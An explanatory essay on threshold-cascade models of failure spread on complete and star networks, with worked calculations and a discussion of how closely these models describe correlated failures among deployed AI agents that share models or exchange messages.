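# Do threshold-cascade results for complete and star networks predict how failures spread among AI agents?

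## Threshold cascades and the ways deployed AI agents depend on one another

A threshold cascade is a chain of failures in which each part of a system works until the failures around it reach some level, then fails too and adds to the pressure on the parts still working. Researchers have used the idea to model bank defaults, overloaded power grids, breaking materials, riots and the spread of opinions. They can calculate exactly how far a cascade spreads in a complete network, where every part connects to every other, and in a star network, where every part connects to a single centre. For most other networks, they have to estimate or simulate it.

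Companies now run AI agents that sometimes exchange messages and very often depend on the same few models. The exact results for complete and star networks may predict how these agents fail together, depending on how closely the agents match the mathematical assumptions, which this section describes first.

### Granovetter's crowd

*Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (Granovetter, 1978) put the model in its standard form. It covers decisions with two options, such as joining a riot or staying out, where the advantages and disadvantages to each person depend on how many others have already joined. Joining gets safer as a riot grows, because the police are less likely to catch any one rioter. A person's threshold is the share of the group that must be rioting before that person joins, so someone whose threshold is zero will riot even if no one else is rioting.

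Suppose each of 100 people in a square has a threshold, the number of others who must be rioting before that person joins. The thresholds run from 0 to 99, with one person at each. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, the person with threshold 1 joins, then the person with threshold 2, and so on until all 100 are rioting. If the person with threshold 1 is replaced by someone with threshold 2, the window still breaks but nobody else joins, even though the average threshold has risen only from 49.5 to 49.51. Granovetter pointed out that newspapers would describe the first crowd as a mob of radicals and the second as solid citizens with a lone troublemaker among them.

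The general rule is short. Write F(x) for the proportion of people whose threshold is at or below x, and r(t) for the proportion rioting at step t. Then

r(t + 1) = F(r(t)),

and the riot stops growing at the first level r where F(r) = r. In the original crowd one person has a threshold of 0, two have a threshold of 1 or less, three have a threshold of 2 or less, so every step adds a rioter. In the altered crowd the number with a threshold of 1 or less is still one, and the count never leaves one. Later work on networks calls F the response function and reads it as a probability: F(x) is the chance that a given part of the system has a threshold at or below x, and F(0) is the chance that it fails with no prompting at all.

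Forecasting with this model requires the whole threshold distribution F, because two crowds with nearly the same average threshold can end up at opposite extremes. This sensitivity comes partly from the assumption that thresholds are perfectly rigid. Macy and Evtushenko (2020) found that, in Granovetter's model, a small amount of randomness in individual behaviour can make the outcome less sensitive to small changes in the crowd, and so more predictable.

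### Watts's network

Everyone in Granovetter's square reacts to the whole crowd, but in *A simple model of global cascades on random networks* (Watts, 2002) each person watches only a limited set of others. In network terms, a node is a part of the system that can fail, a link is a connection through which its failure can affect another part, and a node's neighbours are the nodes it is linked to. In Watts's model, a node switches from "off" to "on" when the fraction of its neighbours that are on reaches its threshold, and it never switches back. "On" can stand for adopting a fashion or for breaking down.

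When a node's threshold is a fraction of its neighbours rather than a fixed number, a node with more neighbours can withstand more failures among them. At a threshold of 0.2, a node with five neighbours fails when one of them does, a node with ten fails when two do, and a node with fifty fails when ten do. Extra links therefore help protect a node from any single failure, but they also give a cascade more routes to spread.

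Watts worked out the balance between these effects for large, randomly wired networks in which each node is linked to only a small fraction of the others. He checked the mathematics by simulating networks of 10,000 nodes, switching on one node at the start and repeating the process 1,000 times. Very large cascades occurred only in a middle range of connectivity, because a network with too few links is too fragmented for anything to spread far, while in one with too many, the typical node is too stable for one failed neighbour to tip it. Even within this range large cascades were rare, and the shocks that triggered them looked no different beforehand from those that didn't spread far. Near the sparse end of the range, there were many small cascades and progressively fewer large ones. Near the dense end, cascades were either small or very large, a kind of instability Watts considered harder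 to anticipate.

The threshold model also differs from the usual epidemic models, in which each contact with an infected person carries a separate chance of infection. Under a threshold rule, the effect of one failed neighbour depends on the state of all the others, so the same failure may have no effect or may push the node over its threshold. An AI agent that picks up an error from a single bad message is closer to the epidemic case, which is one reason to be careful about applying threshold results to agents.

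### The complete graph and the star

Watts's method needs a large, randomly wired network, but a team of a dozen agents is small and has a designed layout. Burkholz, Herrmann and Schweitzer (2018), in *Explicit size distributions of failure cascades redefine systemic risk on finite networks*, derived exact formulas for complete and star networks with any number of nodes.

In a complete graph, such as Granovetter's crowd, every node is linked to every other node. In a star, one hub is linked to each of the other nodes, called leaves, and the leaves have no other links. With 50 nodes, the complete graph has 1,225 links and the star has 49.

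Each node has a threshold, drawn independently at random from F, and a load, which is the pressure from its failed neighbours. A node fails permanently when its load reaches its threshold. The process stops once a step brings no new failures, and the cascade size is the fraction of all nodes that have failed by then. The cascade size varies with the thresholds drawn, and its expected value over all draws is the average systemic risk.

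How much load a failure creates is a separate assumption, and Burkholz and colleagues used three versions of it. Under exposure diversification, which is Watts's rule, a node's load is the fraction of its neighbours that have failed. Under damage diversification, a failed node divides one fixed unit of load among its neighbours. In the fibre bundle model, a failed node's whole load passes to the nodes that still work. This model comes from materials science, where the remaining fibres must carry the weight of one that snaps. The choice of rule makes a large difference on a star. If the hub of a 50-node star fails, each working leaf receives a load of 1 under exposure diversification and 1/49 under damage diversification.

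Burkholz and colleagues also state, citing earlier work by economists on financial networks, that one of these two networks minimises average systemic risk and the other maximises it. If this also held for AI agents, it would be useful to organisations, which can often choose whether their agents report to one coordinator or all talk to each other.

### What connects deployed agents

The agents discussed here are built on large language models. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, describes an agent as a model plus surrounding software that runs a loop. The model plans a step, the software carries it out with a tool (such as a web search, a database update or a piece of code), and the result goes back to the model as input for the next step. A deployed agent is one that people or organisations use for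 work. Many copies of the same design can run at once, and each copy counts as a separate agent with its own working context.

Agents can depend on each other through message links, which are channels that carry one agent's output into another agent's input. The channel can be a direct message, a structured form or a file that both agents use. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025), an earlier guide by the same group, gives a hypothetical but plausible example. A manufacturer's forecasting agent misreads "10.5K units" on a bar chart as 105K. The procurement agent then orders materials for 105,000 units, the planning agent rearranges the factory around them, and the logistics agent books a fleet of trucks. These three agents do their normal work, but they use the forecasting agent's wrong number.

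The other way is a shared dependency, which is a model, tool, library or provider that many agents need to work. In another invented case from Reid and colleagues, a bank's fraud-detection system uses five specialised agents, all fine-tuned from one base model. Fraudsters find a linguistic pattern that the base model consistently misclassifies, and all five agents miss the fraud. Because the agents agree, the system reports high confidence. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. Cutting every message link between the agents would not prevent it, because no agent misled another.

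Many deployments have both. For example, Anthropic documents two ways for its coding agent, Claude Code, to split up a job. Subagents each do a piece of work and return the result to the main agent, although named subagents can also message each other. Members of an agent team message each other directly and coordinate through a shared task list. Going by messages alone, a main agent with unnamed subagents forms a star, and a team comes close to a complete graph. But each teammate is a separate instance of Claude, as Osmani notes in *Claude Code Swarms*. A fault in the model, or an outage at the service that runs it, can therefore hit the whole team at once, whatever the message layout.

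Outside coding, message links between agents are still uncommon. For the 2026 report, Reid and colleagues consulted online marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and start-ups. They found that organisations had plenty of agents but rarely connected them on purpose. Agents came into contact through shared documents, calendars and codebases. Customer-facing systems might pass a query from a routing agent to a specialist agent, often with only one active at a time. These findings come from conversations with a selection of firms in mid-2026, so they are rough and don't include percentages.

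Shared dependencies are easier to count. *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, by Staufer, Feng and colleagues, documents 30 prominent agent products as of 31 December 2025. To qualify, a product had to work with little human oversight, pursue complex goals, act through tools and handle varied tasks, according to the Index's *Further Details* page. Apart from products by Chinese developers, which run their own models, nearly all of the 30 rely on three families of models: OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. Companies incorporated in China account for five of the products. Staufer and colleagues warn that this concentration creates potential single points of failure through outages, price changes and updates that make a model less safe.

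Nine of the 30 products explicitly let the user choose among model providers. This makes the market as a whole less dependent on any one provider, but an agent that a customer builds on a single model still stops working when that model does. HubSpot's Breeze, a tool for building business agents, supports only OpenAI models. The Index also found that twenty products support the Model Context Protocol, a common way of connecting agents to outside tools, while six support Agent-to-Agent, a protocol for communication between agents. Supporting the same protocol makes it easier for agents to share tools, but the count of twenty doesn't measure how many do.

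All of these figures count products, so a product with millions of users counts the same as one with a few thousand. The Index also leaves out coding-only agents and anything companies run purely in-house. The number of running agents that would stop if one provider failed could therefore be much higher or lower than the product counts suggest.

### What counts as a failure

Nodes in a threshold model are either working or failed, but agents can fail in several ways. An agent may give no answer because its provider is down or its software has halted. It may give a wrong answer that looks right, as the forecasting agent did. Or it may take a harmful action, such as breaking into a website. A chatbot often does harm only when a person acts on its output, whereas an agent, as Staufer and colleagues point out, can do harm directly.

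It matters which of these an analyst counts, because one kind of failure can prevent another. The 2026 report by Reid and colleagues describes a hypothetical travel assistant that passes a request to a booking agent. When the request arrives as free text with no departure airport, the booking agent guesses one and buys a business-class ticket from the wrong city. When it arrives as a form with that field empty, the booking agent stops and asks. An analyst counting interrupted agents would record a failure in the second version, while one counting wrong answers would record it in the first. That choice changes the response function F and every cascade size calculated from it.

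Agents also behave more randomly than the rioters in Granovetter's model. Reid and colleagues explain in the 2025 guide that the same agent may respond differently under identical conditions because language models generate output by random sampling. This randomness might make cascades among agents easier to predict, based on Macy and Evtushenko's result, but it also means that an agent may have no fixed threshold to measure.

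A useful forecast would use a system's layout and the chance that a single agent fails under a given load to give the probability that 5, 20 or all 50 of its agents are down at once. The exact formulas for abstract nodes give this probability for complete graphs and stars, provided that the graph has the right links, failed neighbours push a node towards a threshold, and each node's threshold is drawn independently. The last condition looks doubtful for 50 copies of one model, since Reid and colleagues warn that a single flaw can appear identically in every copy.

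## How many nodes fail on a complete graph and on a star

Burkholz and colleagues derived formulas that take the number of nodes, the response function F and a load rule as inputs. The formulas give the probability of every possible cascade size, from no failures to the failure of every node.

### The assumptions and the three load rules

Failed nodes never recover. Thresholds are drawn independently at random at the start, and the cascade is deterministic after that, so two runs differ only if their thresholds differ.

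The thresholds can follow any distribution, and the hub of a star can have a different one from its leaves, so the hub can be sturdier than the leaves. Burkholz and colleagues also point out that the derivation works for any model, with or without thresholds, in which a node's chance of having failed depends only on how many of its neighbours have failed.

The load rules differ in how much pressure those failures create. In the table, N is the number of nodes, and every node in the fibre bundle model starts with a load of 1.

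| Load on | Exposure diversification | Damage diversification | Fibre bundle model |
|---|---|---|---|
| a working node in a complete graph, after k failures | k/(N − 1) | k/(N − 1) | N/(N − k) |
| the hub of a star, after k leaves have failed | k/(N − 1) | k | k + 1 |
| a working leaf, after j leaves and then the hub have failed | 1 | 1/(N − 1) | 1 + (j + 1)/(N − 1 − j) |

(For the last entry, the paper prints only the load that the hub passes on. The leaf's own starting load of 1 has to be added, or leaves would get safer when the hub broke.)

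Exposure diversification and damage diversification give the same results on a complete graph because all nodes have the same number of neighbours. They differ widely on a star. Under damage diversification, a leaf that fails puts its whole unit of load on the hub, its only neighbour, while the hub's own unit is split among the N − 1 leaves when it fails.

### The complete graph

Write L(k) for the load on a working node once k others have failed. The probability that exactly k of the N nodes end up failing is

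P(k) = C(N, k) × p(k) × (1 − F(L(k)))^(N − k).

- C(N, k) is the number of ways to choose k nodes out of N.
- p(k) is the chance that one particular group of k nodes all fail without any help from outside the group.
- (1 − F(L(k)))^(N − k) is the chance that all the remaining nodes hold. Each of them faces the load L(k) and survives it with probability 1 − F(L(k)).

These probabilities multiply because the thresholds are independent. Summing over all possible groups counts nothing twice because each draw of thresholds leads to only one final set of failed nodes.

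The difficult part is p(k), because low thresholds aren't enough. They must also be staggered so that the failures so far always trigger another, until all k nodes have failed. *Large Deviations and Critical Scaling in the Finite-Population Granovetter Threshold Model* (Fontanari, 2026) explains this by sorting the group's thresholds from lowest to highest. Its model starts with one node that has certainly failed, but the same reasoning works when nodes fail unprompted. The lowest threshold must be zero or less, the next at most L(1), the one after that at most L(2), up to L(k − 1) for the last. If any threshold exceeds its limit, the cascade stops early, as it did when one rioter's threshold changed in Granovetter's crowd.

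Gaps are very common. Suppose one node has failed and the thresholds of 50 others are drawn uniformly at random from the range in which the whole group could fail. Fontanari's formula for this case gives only about a 5% chance that all 50 fail.

To calculate p(k), start from p(0) = 1 and work upwards. Burkholz and colleagues use the recursion

p(k) = Σ (−1)^(k + l + 1) × C(k, l) × F(L(l))^(k − l) × p(l), summed over l from 0 to k − 1.

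The alternating signs correct for double counting. With two nodes, the recursion becomes p(2) = 2 × F(L(1)) × p(1) − F(0)². The positive term covers the two ways one node can fail unprompted while the other has a threshold of at most L(1). This term counts twice the draws in which both nodes fail unprompted, so the formula subtracts them once.

There is an easier way to get the same numbers, which also serves as a check. Fontanari (2026), in *Exact Solution of Granovetter's Threshold Model for a Finite Population*, starts from the fact that a cascade within a group of k nodes has to stop somewhere, so the probabilities of all its possible sizes add up to 1. Carried over to nodes that fail unprompted, this gives

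p(k) = 1 − Σ C(k, l) × p(l) × (1 − F(L(l)))^(k − l), again summed over l from 0 to k − 1.

Both recursions are quick to compute for a small network. Fontanari found that beyond about 100 nodes, rounding errors build up until the results are useless, so he switched to simulation. That limit matters little for a team of a dozen agents.

Four nodes are few enough to do by hand. Let F(x) = 0.1 + 0.6x, capped at 1, so that each node has a 10% chance of failing unprompted. (The numbers that follow are a calculation made with the formulas, not results from the paper.) After 0, 1, 2 and 3 failures the load is 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, and F at those loads is 0.1, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7. Then:

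- p(1) = 0.1
- p(2) = 1 − 0.9² − 2 × 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.05
- p(3) = 1 − 0.9³ − 3 × 0.1 × 0.7² − 3 × 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.049

Exactly two failures can occur in six possible pairs. Both nodes in a given pair fail, without any failures outside the pair, with probability 0.05, and the other two nodes both survive a load of 2/3 with probability 0.5². The probability of exactly two failures is therefore 6 × 0.05 × 0.25 = 0.075. The probabilities of 0 to 4 failures are 0.6561, 0.1372, 0.0750, 0.0588 and 0.0729. Total collapse is more likely than losing exactly three nodes because a fourth node with three failed neighbours has a 70% chance of failing too.

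An older formula gives the same figures. Dobson, Carreras and Newman (2003), in *A probabilistic loading-dependent model of cascading failure and possible implications for blackouts*, studied components with random initial loads, where each failure adds a fixed amount to the load on every other component. When the initial loads are evenly spread, which corresponds to a linear F, p(k) can be calculated without recursion. If d is the chance that a component fails unprompted and each failure adds q to the failure probability of the others, then p(k) = d × (kq + d)^(k − 1). With d = 0.1 and q = 0.2, p(4) is 0.1 × 0.9³ = 0.0729, as before.

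### The star

A cascade on a star is short. Some nodes fail on their own, the failed leaves may bring down the hub, and the hub may bring down more leaves. The cascade then ends because the remaining leaves' only neighbour, the hub, has already failed. Burkholz and colleagues could therefore add up three cases, based on what happens to the hub. Let H be the hub's response function and h(j) its load after j leaves have failed. Let a be the load on a leaf once the hub has failed, which is 1 under exposure diversification and 1/(N − 1) under damage diversification.

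**The hub survives.** Leaves fail only if they do so unprompted, and the hub withstands all k of them:

C(N − 1, k) × F(0)^k × (1 − F(0))^(N − 1 − k) × (1 − H(h(k))).

**The hub fails unprompted.** Every leaf then faces the load a, and k − 1 of them fail:

H(0) × C(N − 1, k − 1) × F(a)^(k − 1) × (1 − F(a))^(N − k).

**The hub fails after j leaves.** These j leaves fail unprompted, the hub's threshold lies between 0 and h(j), and a further k − 1 − j leaves survive at first but give way when the hub does:

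C(N − 1, k − 1) × Σ C(k − 1, j) × F(0)^j × (H(h(j)) − H(0)) × (F(a) − F(0))^(k − 1 − j) × (1 − F(a))^(N − k), summed over j from 1 to k − 1.

The published formula is longer in the middle case because, in the fibre bundle model, the load on a leaf depends on how many leaves failed together with the hub. Under the other two rules, the load doesn't depend on that number, so the sum reduces to the single term above.

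Suppose all four nodes in a star, including the hub, have the same F as before. Under exposure diversification, exactly two nodes can fail in three ways. Two leaves fail and the hub survives (probability 0.0135), the hub fails and causes one leaf to fail (0.0189), or one leaf fails and causes the hub to fail while the other two leaves survive (0.0054). The total probability is 0.0378.

Under damage diversification, a single failed leaf puts a load of 1 on the hub, which then fails with probability 0.7 instead of 0.3. If two leaves fail, the hub is certain to fail. But when the hub fails, each surviving leaf receives a load of only 1/3, and its total chance of failing is 0.3 instead of 0.7.

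| | Complete graph | Star, exposure diversification | Star, damage diversification |
|---|---|---|---|
| No failures | 0.6561 | 0.6561 | 0.6561 |
| 1 failure | 0.1372 | 0.1728 | 0.1072 |
| 2 failures | 0.0750 | 0.0378 | 0.1323 |
| 3 failures | 0.0588 | 0.0696 | 0.0882 |
| All 4 fail | 0.0729 | 0.0637 | 0.0162 |
| Mean fraction failed | 0.189 | 0.178 | 0.175 |
| Chance that the hub fails | – | 0.160 | 0.271 |

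The top row is the same throughout because a cascade can't begin until some node fails on its own, and the network doesn't affect whether that happens. The means are also close, so average systemic risk barely distinguishes these systems. But failure of all four nodes is 4.5 times as common in the complete graph as in the star with damage diversification. The hub of that star is less safe, failing in 27.1% of cases instead of 16%.

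Whether the difference matters depends on what the nodes are for. If every failure does the same harm, the mean number of failures is the right number to compare, but if one surviving node can keep a service going, the chance that every node fails matters far more.

### The same thresholds with 50 nodes

The gap widens as the network grows. With the same F(x) = 0.1 + 0.6x but 50 nodes, the formulas give the following.

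| 50 nodes | Mean fraction failed | Chance that at least half fail |
|---|---|---|
| Complete graph | 0.240 | about 6% |
| Star, exposure diversification | 0.195 | about 16% |
| Star, damage diversification | 0.130 | less than one in a billion |

On average, fewer nodes fail on the star with exposure diversification than on the complete graph, but the star is nearly three times as likely to lose half its nodes. Almost all of that risk comes from the hub. About a tenth of the leaves fail when the hub survives, compared with about seven tenths when it fails.

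With even more nodes, the complete graph becomes predictable. In an infinitely large one, the cascade stops where F(x) = x, which is x = 0.25 here. Each failure leads to 0.6 more on average, so the 10% of nodes that fail unprompted grow to 25%. *Exact Scaling Theory of Social Tipping Phenomena in Finite Populations* (Ishikawa and Fontanari, 2026) gives a formula for the random variation around this value, which shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of nodes. For these thresholds, the standard deviation is about 15 percentage points at 50 nodes and 1 point at 10,000, so the average is a good forecast at the larger size.

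On the star, the fraction of nodes that fail does not settle on a single value in this way. Burkholz and colleagues derived the limit under exposure diversification as the number of leaves goes to infinity. The fraction of leaves that fail unprompted becomes F(0), so the hub's load is also F(0) and the hub fails with probability F(F(0)). If the hub fails, a fraction F(1) of all nodes fails. Otherwise the fraction stays at F(0). With the thresholds used here, 10% of the nodes fail in 84% of cases and 70% fail in the other 16%. The average is 19.6%, which matches neither outcome.

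Adding more leaves to the star does not average out this variation, because the result still depends on the threshold of one node, the hub.

### Two peaks on a complete graph

The straight-line F in the example is a fairly simple case. Burkholz and colleagues instead used normally distributed thresholds with a mean of 0.5 on a complete graph of 50 nodes, and varied the standard deviation. When thresholds differed a lot between nodes, cascade sizes clustered symmetrically around one value. As thresholds became more similar, the distribution of cascade sizes spread out and then split into two peaks, so a cascade tended to be either small or very large. More uniform nodes made the system harder to predict because nodes with similar thresholds tend to withstand failures up to about the same point and then fail together.

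To see whether the effect fades with size, they simulated complete graphs of up to ten million nodes, 10,000 times for each size, at a standard deviation of 0.4. The two peaks were still there. The paper concludes that formulas for infinite networks are misleading for practically all real systems, up to a hundred million nodes.

This conclusion is too general, because a standard deviation of 0.4 is a special case. The slope of F at the point where the cascade would settle in an infinite network determines how strongly chance variation grows. At a slope of 1, the critical point, each failure triggers on average exactly one more, and a slight surplus of low thresholds can make a cascade much larger. With a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.4, the slope at 0.5 is 0.997. The simulated networks were therefore almost exactly critical, and physicists expect broad distributions at the critical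 point even in large systems.

The peaks also get closer together as the network grows. A rough calculation based on the size of the random variation in the thresholds puts them less than ten percentage points apart at ten million nodes, one below 50% and the other above. At that size, the two peaks no longer represent a minor incident and a total collapse.

Other threshold distributions do produce two possible outcomes in very large networks. Ishikawa and Fontanari studied a complete graph in which a fixed fraction of nodes has failed at the start and the thresholds of the rest follow a symmetrical, single-peaked distribution between 0 and 1. The critical starting fraction is one ninth. Just below it, the cascade stops after about a quarter of the nodes have failed, and just above it, every node fails. At exactly one ninth, in the limit of large networks, half the runs stop at a quarter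 and the other half reach every node. The mean fraction of failed nodes is then five eighths, but no run ends near that value.

Even here, the range of starting fractions that leaves the outcome uncertain narrows as the network grows, in proportion to 1/√N. It is a hundred times wider for 100 nodes than for a million. This is the better reason to take two-peaked distributions seriously in a small team, which can show them further from the critical point than a large network can. The large-network formulas also predict exact probabilities poorly near that point. In Ishikawa and Fontanari's simulations, the chance of a complete cascade still differed visibly from the large-network prediction at ten million nodes. The exact recursion is the right method for a dozen or a hundred nodes.

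### Networks with several hubs

Cascade sizes on stars and other networks with hubs can have two peaks even without a critical point. *Efficient message passing for cascade size distributions* (Burkholz, 2019) extended the exact calculation from stars to all trees, which are networks without loops. The method starts at the outermost nodes and works inwards. At each node it combines the cascade size distributions of the branches below, with separate calculations for whether or not the next node inwards has failed. It also tracks the order of failures, because otherwise a node could count as both the cause and the result of the same neighbour's failure.

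Burkholz compared the method with a million simulated cascades on each of three networks, including one of corporate ownership. On the tree and the ownership network, the threshold model's distribution of cascade sizes had several peaks, which roughly corresponded to no hubs failing, one failing, two failing and so on. The thresholds were far from critical, and the average changed only gradually when Burkholz adjusted them, so the average alone would not have revealed the separate peaks. Long chains of nodes blurred the peaks because a cascade can stop at many places along a chain.

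The company network contains some loops, so the method is only approximate there, though it matched the simulations closely. On a third network, which has more loops, it predicted the right peaks but made them somewhat too narrow.

On the same three networks, Burkholz also ran an epidemic-style model, in which each failed neighbour has a separate chance of passing on the failure. It gave a single peak every time. The settings made the hubs very likely to fail but gave them little extra influence over their neighbours. The result therefore suggests that a hub creates two peaks only when its survival is uncertain and its failure does a lot of harm, not that epidemic-style spread always has one peak.

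### Limiting the damage a hub can do

Damage diversification removes the second of these conditions. In the example's 50-node star, the hub fails in more than 98% of cases, but each leaf then receives a load of only 1/49, which raises its chance of failing from 10% to about 11%. Burkholz and colleagues likewise found that, with normally distributed thresholds, the star had a single peak under damage diversification, even at low standard deviations where exposure diversification gave two.

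The idea comes from earlier work on banks by Burkholz, Garas and Schweitzer (2015). *How Damage Diversification Can Reduce Systemic Risk* compares spreading each bank's lending over many borrowers, called exposure diversification, with capping how much any one bank may owe in total. Under exposure diversification, a lender with ten borrowers loses a tenth of its exposure when one defaults. Only the cap limits the damage when a bank that has borrowed from everyone fails, because that bank then owes each lender only a little.

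They calculated average cascade sizes for very large random networks, some with similar numbers of links per node and some with a few big hubs, and checked the method against simulations with 1,000 nodes. Damage diversification gave a lower average except in a narrow range of threshold settings in the network without big hubs, where the system shifts from nearly safe to nearly complete failure.

The hubs themselves do worse under this rule. Each extra neighbour can add load, and the load isn't averaged across neighbours, so a node's risk always rises with its number of links. Under exposure diversification, having many neighbours lowers a node's risk when those neighbours are unlikely to fail and raises it when they are likely to. Suppose thresholds have a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.25, and each neighbour fails with probability 0.4. A node with a great many neighbours has a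 load close to 0.4 and fails about 34% of the time, while a node with one neighbour has a load of either 0 or 1 and fails about 40% of the time. If neighbours fail with probability 0.6 instead, the well-connected node fails about 66% of the time and the node with one neighbour about 60%.

Damage diversification therefore exposes hubs to more risk for the benefit of the other nodes. According to the paper, a bank would have little reason to accept this unless being well connected also benefited it in normal times. The problem is smaller when one organisation owns the whole network and can decide that losing the hub is acceptable. But a star has no connections left once its hub fails, even though the model counts only one failed node out of N. This low cascade size is misleading if the leaves can't do useful work without the hub.

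### Load that grows as nodes fail

In the fibre bundle model the total load never shrinks, so on a complete graph each failure increases the load on every survivor. With 30 nodes and a starting load of 1, each survivor carries 2 after 15 failures and 10 after 27. Few thresholds are high enough to withstand such an increase. Burkholz and colleagues found that cascades on a complete graph of 30 nodes either stopped early or made every node fail, and the distribution of cascade sizes had a sharp peak at total failure.

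On a star of 50 nodes, the same rule produces less severe cascades. The hub takes on the load of each leaf that breaks, and if the hub breaks, it passes its load to the leaves still working. After that, any leaf that breaks has no working neighbour, so its load disappears from the system. Cascade sizes covered a wider range than on the complete graph. For some thresholds they still had two peaks, depending on whether the hub survived, but the peaks were often close together. The difference between the networks comes partly from a modelling choice. On the complete graph, load can always move to another node, but the star model adds no new links to replace a broken hub. A system that reroutes work after losing its hub would be closer to the complete graph.

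Cascades can also be all-or-nothing when every failure adds the same fixed amount of load to the other components. Dobson and colleagues gave an example with 1,000 components. Each has a 0.01% chance of failing at the start, and each failure raises the load on the others by 0.2% of the range of initial loads. Nothing fails in 90% of cases, all 1,000 components fail in 8%, and most of the remaining 2% are small cascades. No cascade stops between 500 and 999 failures, because 500 failures add enough load to break every component that is left.

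The average in this example is about 77 failed components, or just under 8%. An engineer who planned for 77 failures would have prepared unnecessarily nine times out of ten and far too little in most of the other cases. *Cascade Size Distributions* (2019) observes that most methods for limiting cascades nevertheless use average sizes or simulated samples. An average is easier to calculate and optimise, and it is also accurate for a large complete graph far from its critical point. For a small network, or one that depends on a hub, the probability that failures exceed what the system can tolerate is more useful, and the exact formulas give it directly.

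## Which of the two networks loses less on average

Burkholz and colleagues claim only cautiously that one of the two networks minimises average systemic risk and the other maximises it. In the introduction to their published paper, they limit the claim to "many models", and in the discussion they write only that the two networks "appear to be" the extremes. They don't say which of the two is safer. They cite a handbook chapter and a paper on banks, both from 2015 and both by the economists Daron Acemoglu, Asuman Ozdaglar and Alireza Tahbaz-Salehi, rather than proving that either network is an extreme. Neither work uses the threshold model, and only the chapter ranks a star network.

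### The same average with larger swings

In the handbook chapter, *Networks, Shocks, and Systemic Risk* (Acemoglu, Ozdaglar and Tahbaz-Salehi, 2015), the three economists set out a model general enough to cover firms that buy from each other, people who influence each other and banks that lend to each other. Each node i has a state x_i, which can be any number. It might be a firm's output, so higher is better. The states depend on one another through

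x_i = f(Σ w_ij x_j + ε_i), summed over all nodes j.

- w_ij is the weight that node i gives to node j. Each node's weights add up to 1, so it responds to a weighted average of its neighbours, much as it does under exposure diversification.
- ε_i is a random shock to node i. The shocks are small and independent, average zero and have the same variance σ².
- f is the interaction function, which turns a node's inputs into its state.

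Without shocks, every state is zero. If f is a straight line, the expected total of all the states is also zero in any network, because good and bad shocks cancel on average. A star and a complete graph therefore do equally well on average, but the star's total varies more.

The reason is that a shock to the hub reaches every node. Acemoglu and colleagues measure this with each node's Bonacich centrality, v_i, which is proportional to how much a shock to node i changes the total, both directly and through other nodes. The variance of the total is σ² × f′(0)² × Σ v_i², where f′(0) is the slope of f at zero.

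Suppose there are ten nodes and the slope is 0.5, so a change loses half its strength at each step. In the complete graph, every node has a centrality of 2. In the star, the hub's centrality is 1 + 0.5 × 10/(1 − 0.5) = 11 and each leaf's is 1. The centralities add up to 20 in both networks, but their squares add up to 40 in the complete graph and 130 in the star, so the star's total has 3.25 times the variance.

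The chapter's star differs slightly from the cascade paper's. In the chapter's version, every node depends on the hub, including the hub itself, and no node depends on a leaf. If the hub instead gives equal weight to its nine leaves, the squares add up to about 72 (calculated from the same definitions), so the star still varies more than the complete graph, but by a smaller margin.

Whether larger swings are bad depends on how an analyst scores the total. Under a concave measure, a gain adds less to the score than an equal loss subtracts, so variation lowers the average score. Acemoglu and colleagues prove that, under any such measure, the star does worst of all networks and the regular networks do best. A network is regular if every node has the same total weight in the inputs of the others, as in a complete graph or a ring. Under a convex measure, variation raises the average score, so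 the star does best and the regular networks do worst.

This result is about volatility, and it looks like the source of the claim that one network minimises risk and the other maximises it. Average cascade size is a linear measure because it counts the fiftieth failure the same as the first. When both the measure and the interactions are linear, the chapter's model gives no difference between networks. The volatility result would matter to someone who thinks losing 50 agents at once is more than ten times as bad as losing five.

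### When nodes respond unevenly to good and bad news

The average can depend on the network if f itself is curved. With a concave f, a fall in a node's inputs hurts it more than an equal rise helps it, so a node does better when its inputs are steady. In a complete graph, each node's inputs are steadier because it averages over all the others, whose ups and downs partly cancel. With a convex f, a rise helps more than a fall hurts, so the same averaging leaves the node worse off.

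Acemoglu and colleagues prove that, of all symmetric networks in which no node depends on itself, the complete graph has the best expected total when f is concave and the worst when f is convex. In a symmetric network, any two nodes give each other the same weight. A star isn't symmetric, because a leaf depends entirely on the hub while the hub depends only slightly on each leaf. The star is therefore outside this theorem, and the result that does cover it doesn't compare average losses.

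The chapter does contain a formula that can fill the gap. For small shocks, the expected total is

½ × σ² × f″(0) × Σ v_m × ℓ_mi², summed over all pairs of nodes m and i.

Here ℓ_mi is the effect on node m of a shock to node i, by all routes, and f″(0) measures the curvature of f, which is negative if f is concave. With ten nodes and a slope of 0.5, the sum comes to about 24 for the complete graph, 33 for a star with two-way links and 62 for the chapter's one-way star. A concave f turns these numbers into losses, so the complete graph loses least. A convex f turns them into gains, and the one-way star gains most. (The three sums are a calculation, not figures from the chapter.)

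Which network loses less on average therefore depends on the shape of f near the system's normal operating point. This result only partly carries over to threshold models, because the formula assumes that f is smooth and that the shocks are small and average zero. In a threshold model, a node jumps from working to failed, and no good shocks offset the failures.

### Small and large shocks to banks

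The second cited work, *Systemic Risk and Stability in Financial Networks* (Acemoglu, Ozdaglar and Tahbaz-Salehi, 2015), is closer to a cascade. It models *n* banks that owe each other money. Each bank normally earns *a* on its investments and must pay *v* to depositors and other outside creditors before paying other banks. A shock then cuts one bank's earnings by *ε*. If that bank can't pay its debts in full, it defaults, and the banks it owes share whatever is left in proportion to their claims. Those banks may then default too.

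The critical shock is

ε* = n(a − v).

Since a − v is what a bank has left after paying its outside creditors, ε* is the spare cash of the whole system. If the debts between banks are large enough for losses to spread, the complete network is the most stable for shocks below ε*, both on average and in the worst case. A ring, where each bank owes everything to the next one, is the least stable. For shocks above ε*, every bank in the complete network defaults, and the complete network and the ring are both the least stable. Networks made of groups of banks with only weak links between the groups are more stable.

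For example, suppose ten banks each earn 30, owe 28 to outside creditors, owe 50 to other banks and are owed 50 by them. Each has 2 to spare, so the critical shock is 20. The paper's payment rules give the following numbers of defaults.

| Network of ten banks | Shock of 15 | Shock of 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 1 | 10 |
| Ring | 7 | 10 |
| Two separate groups of five, each complete | 5 | 5 |

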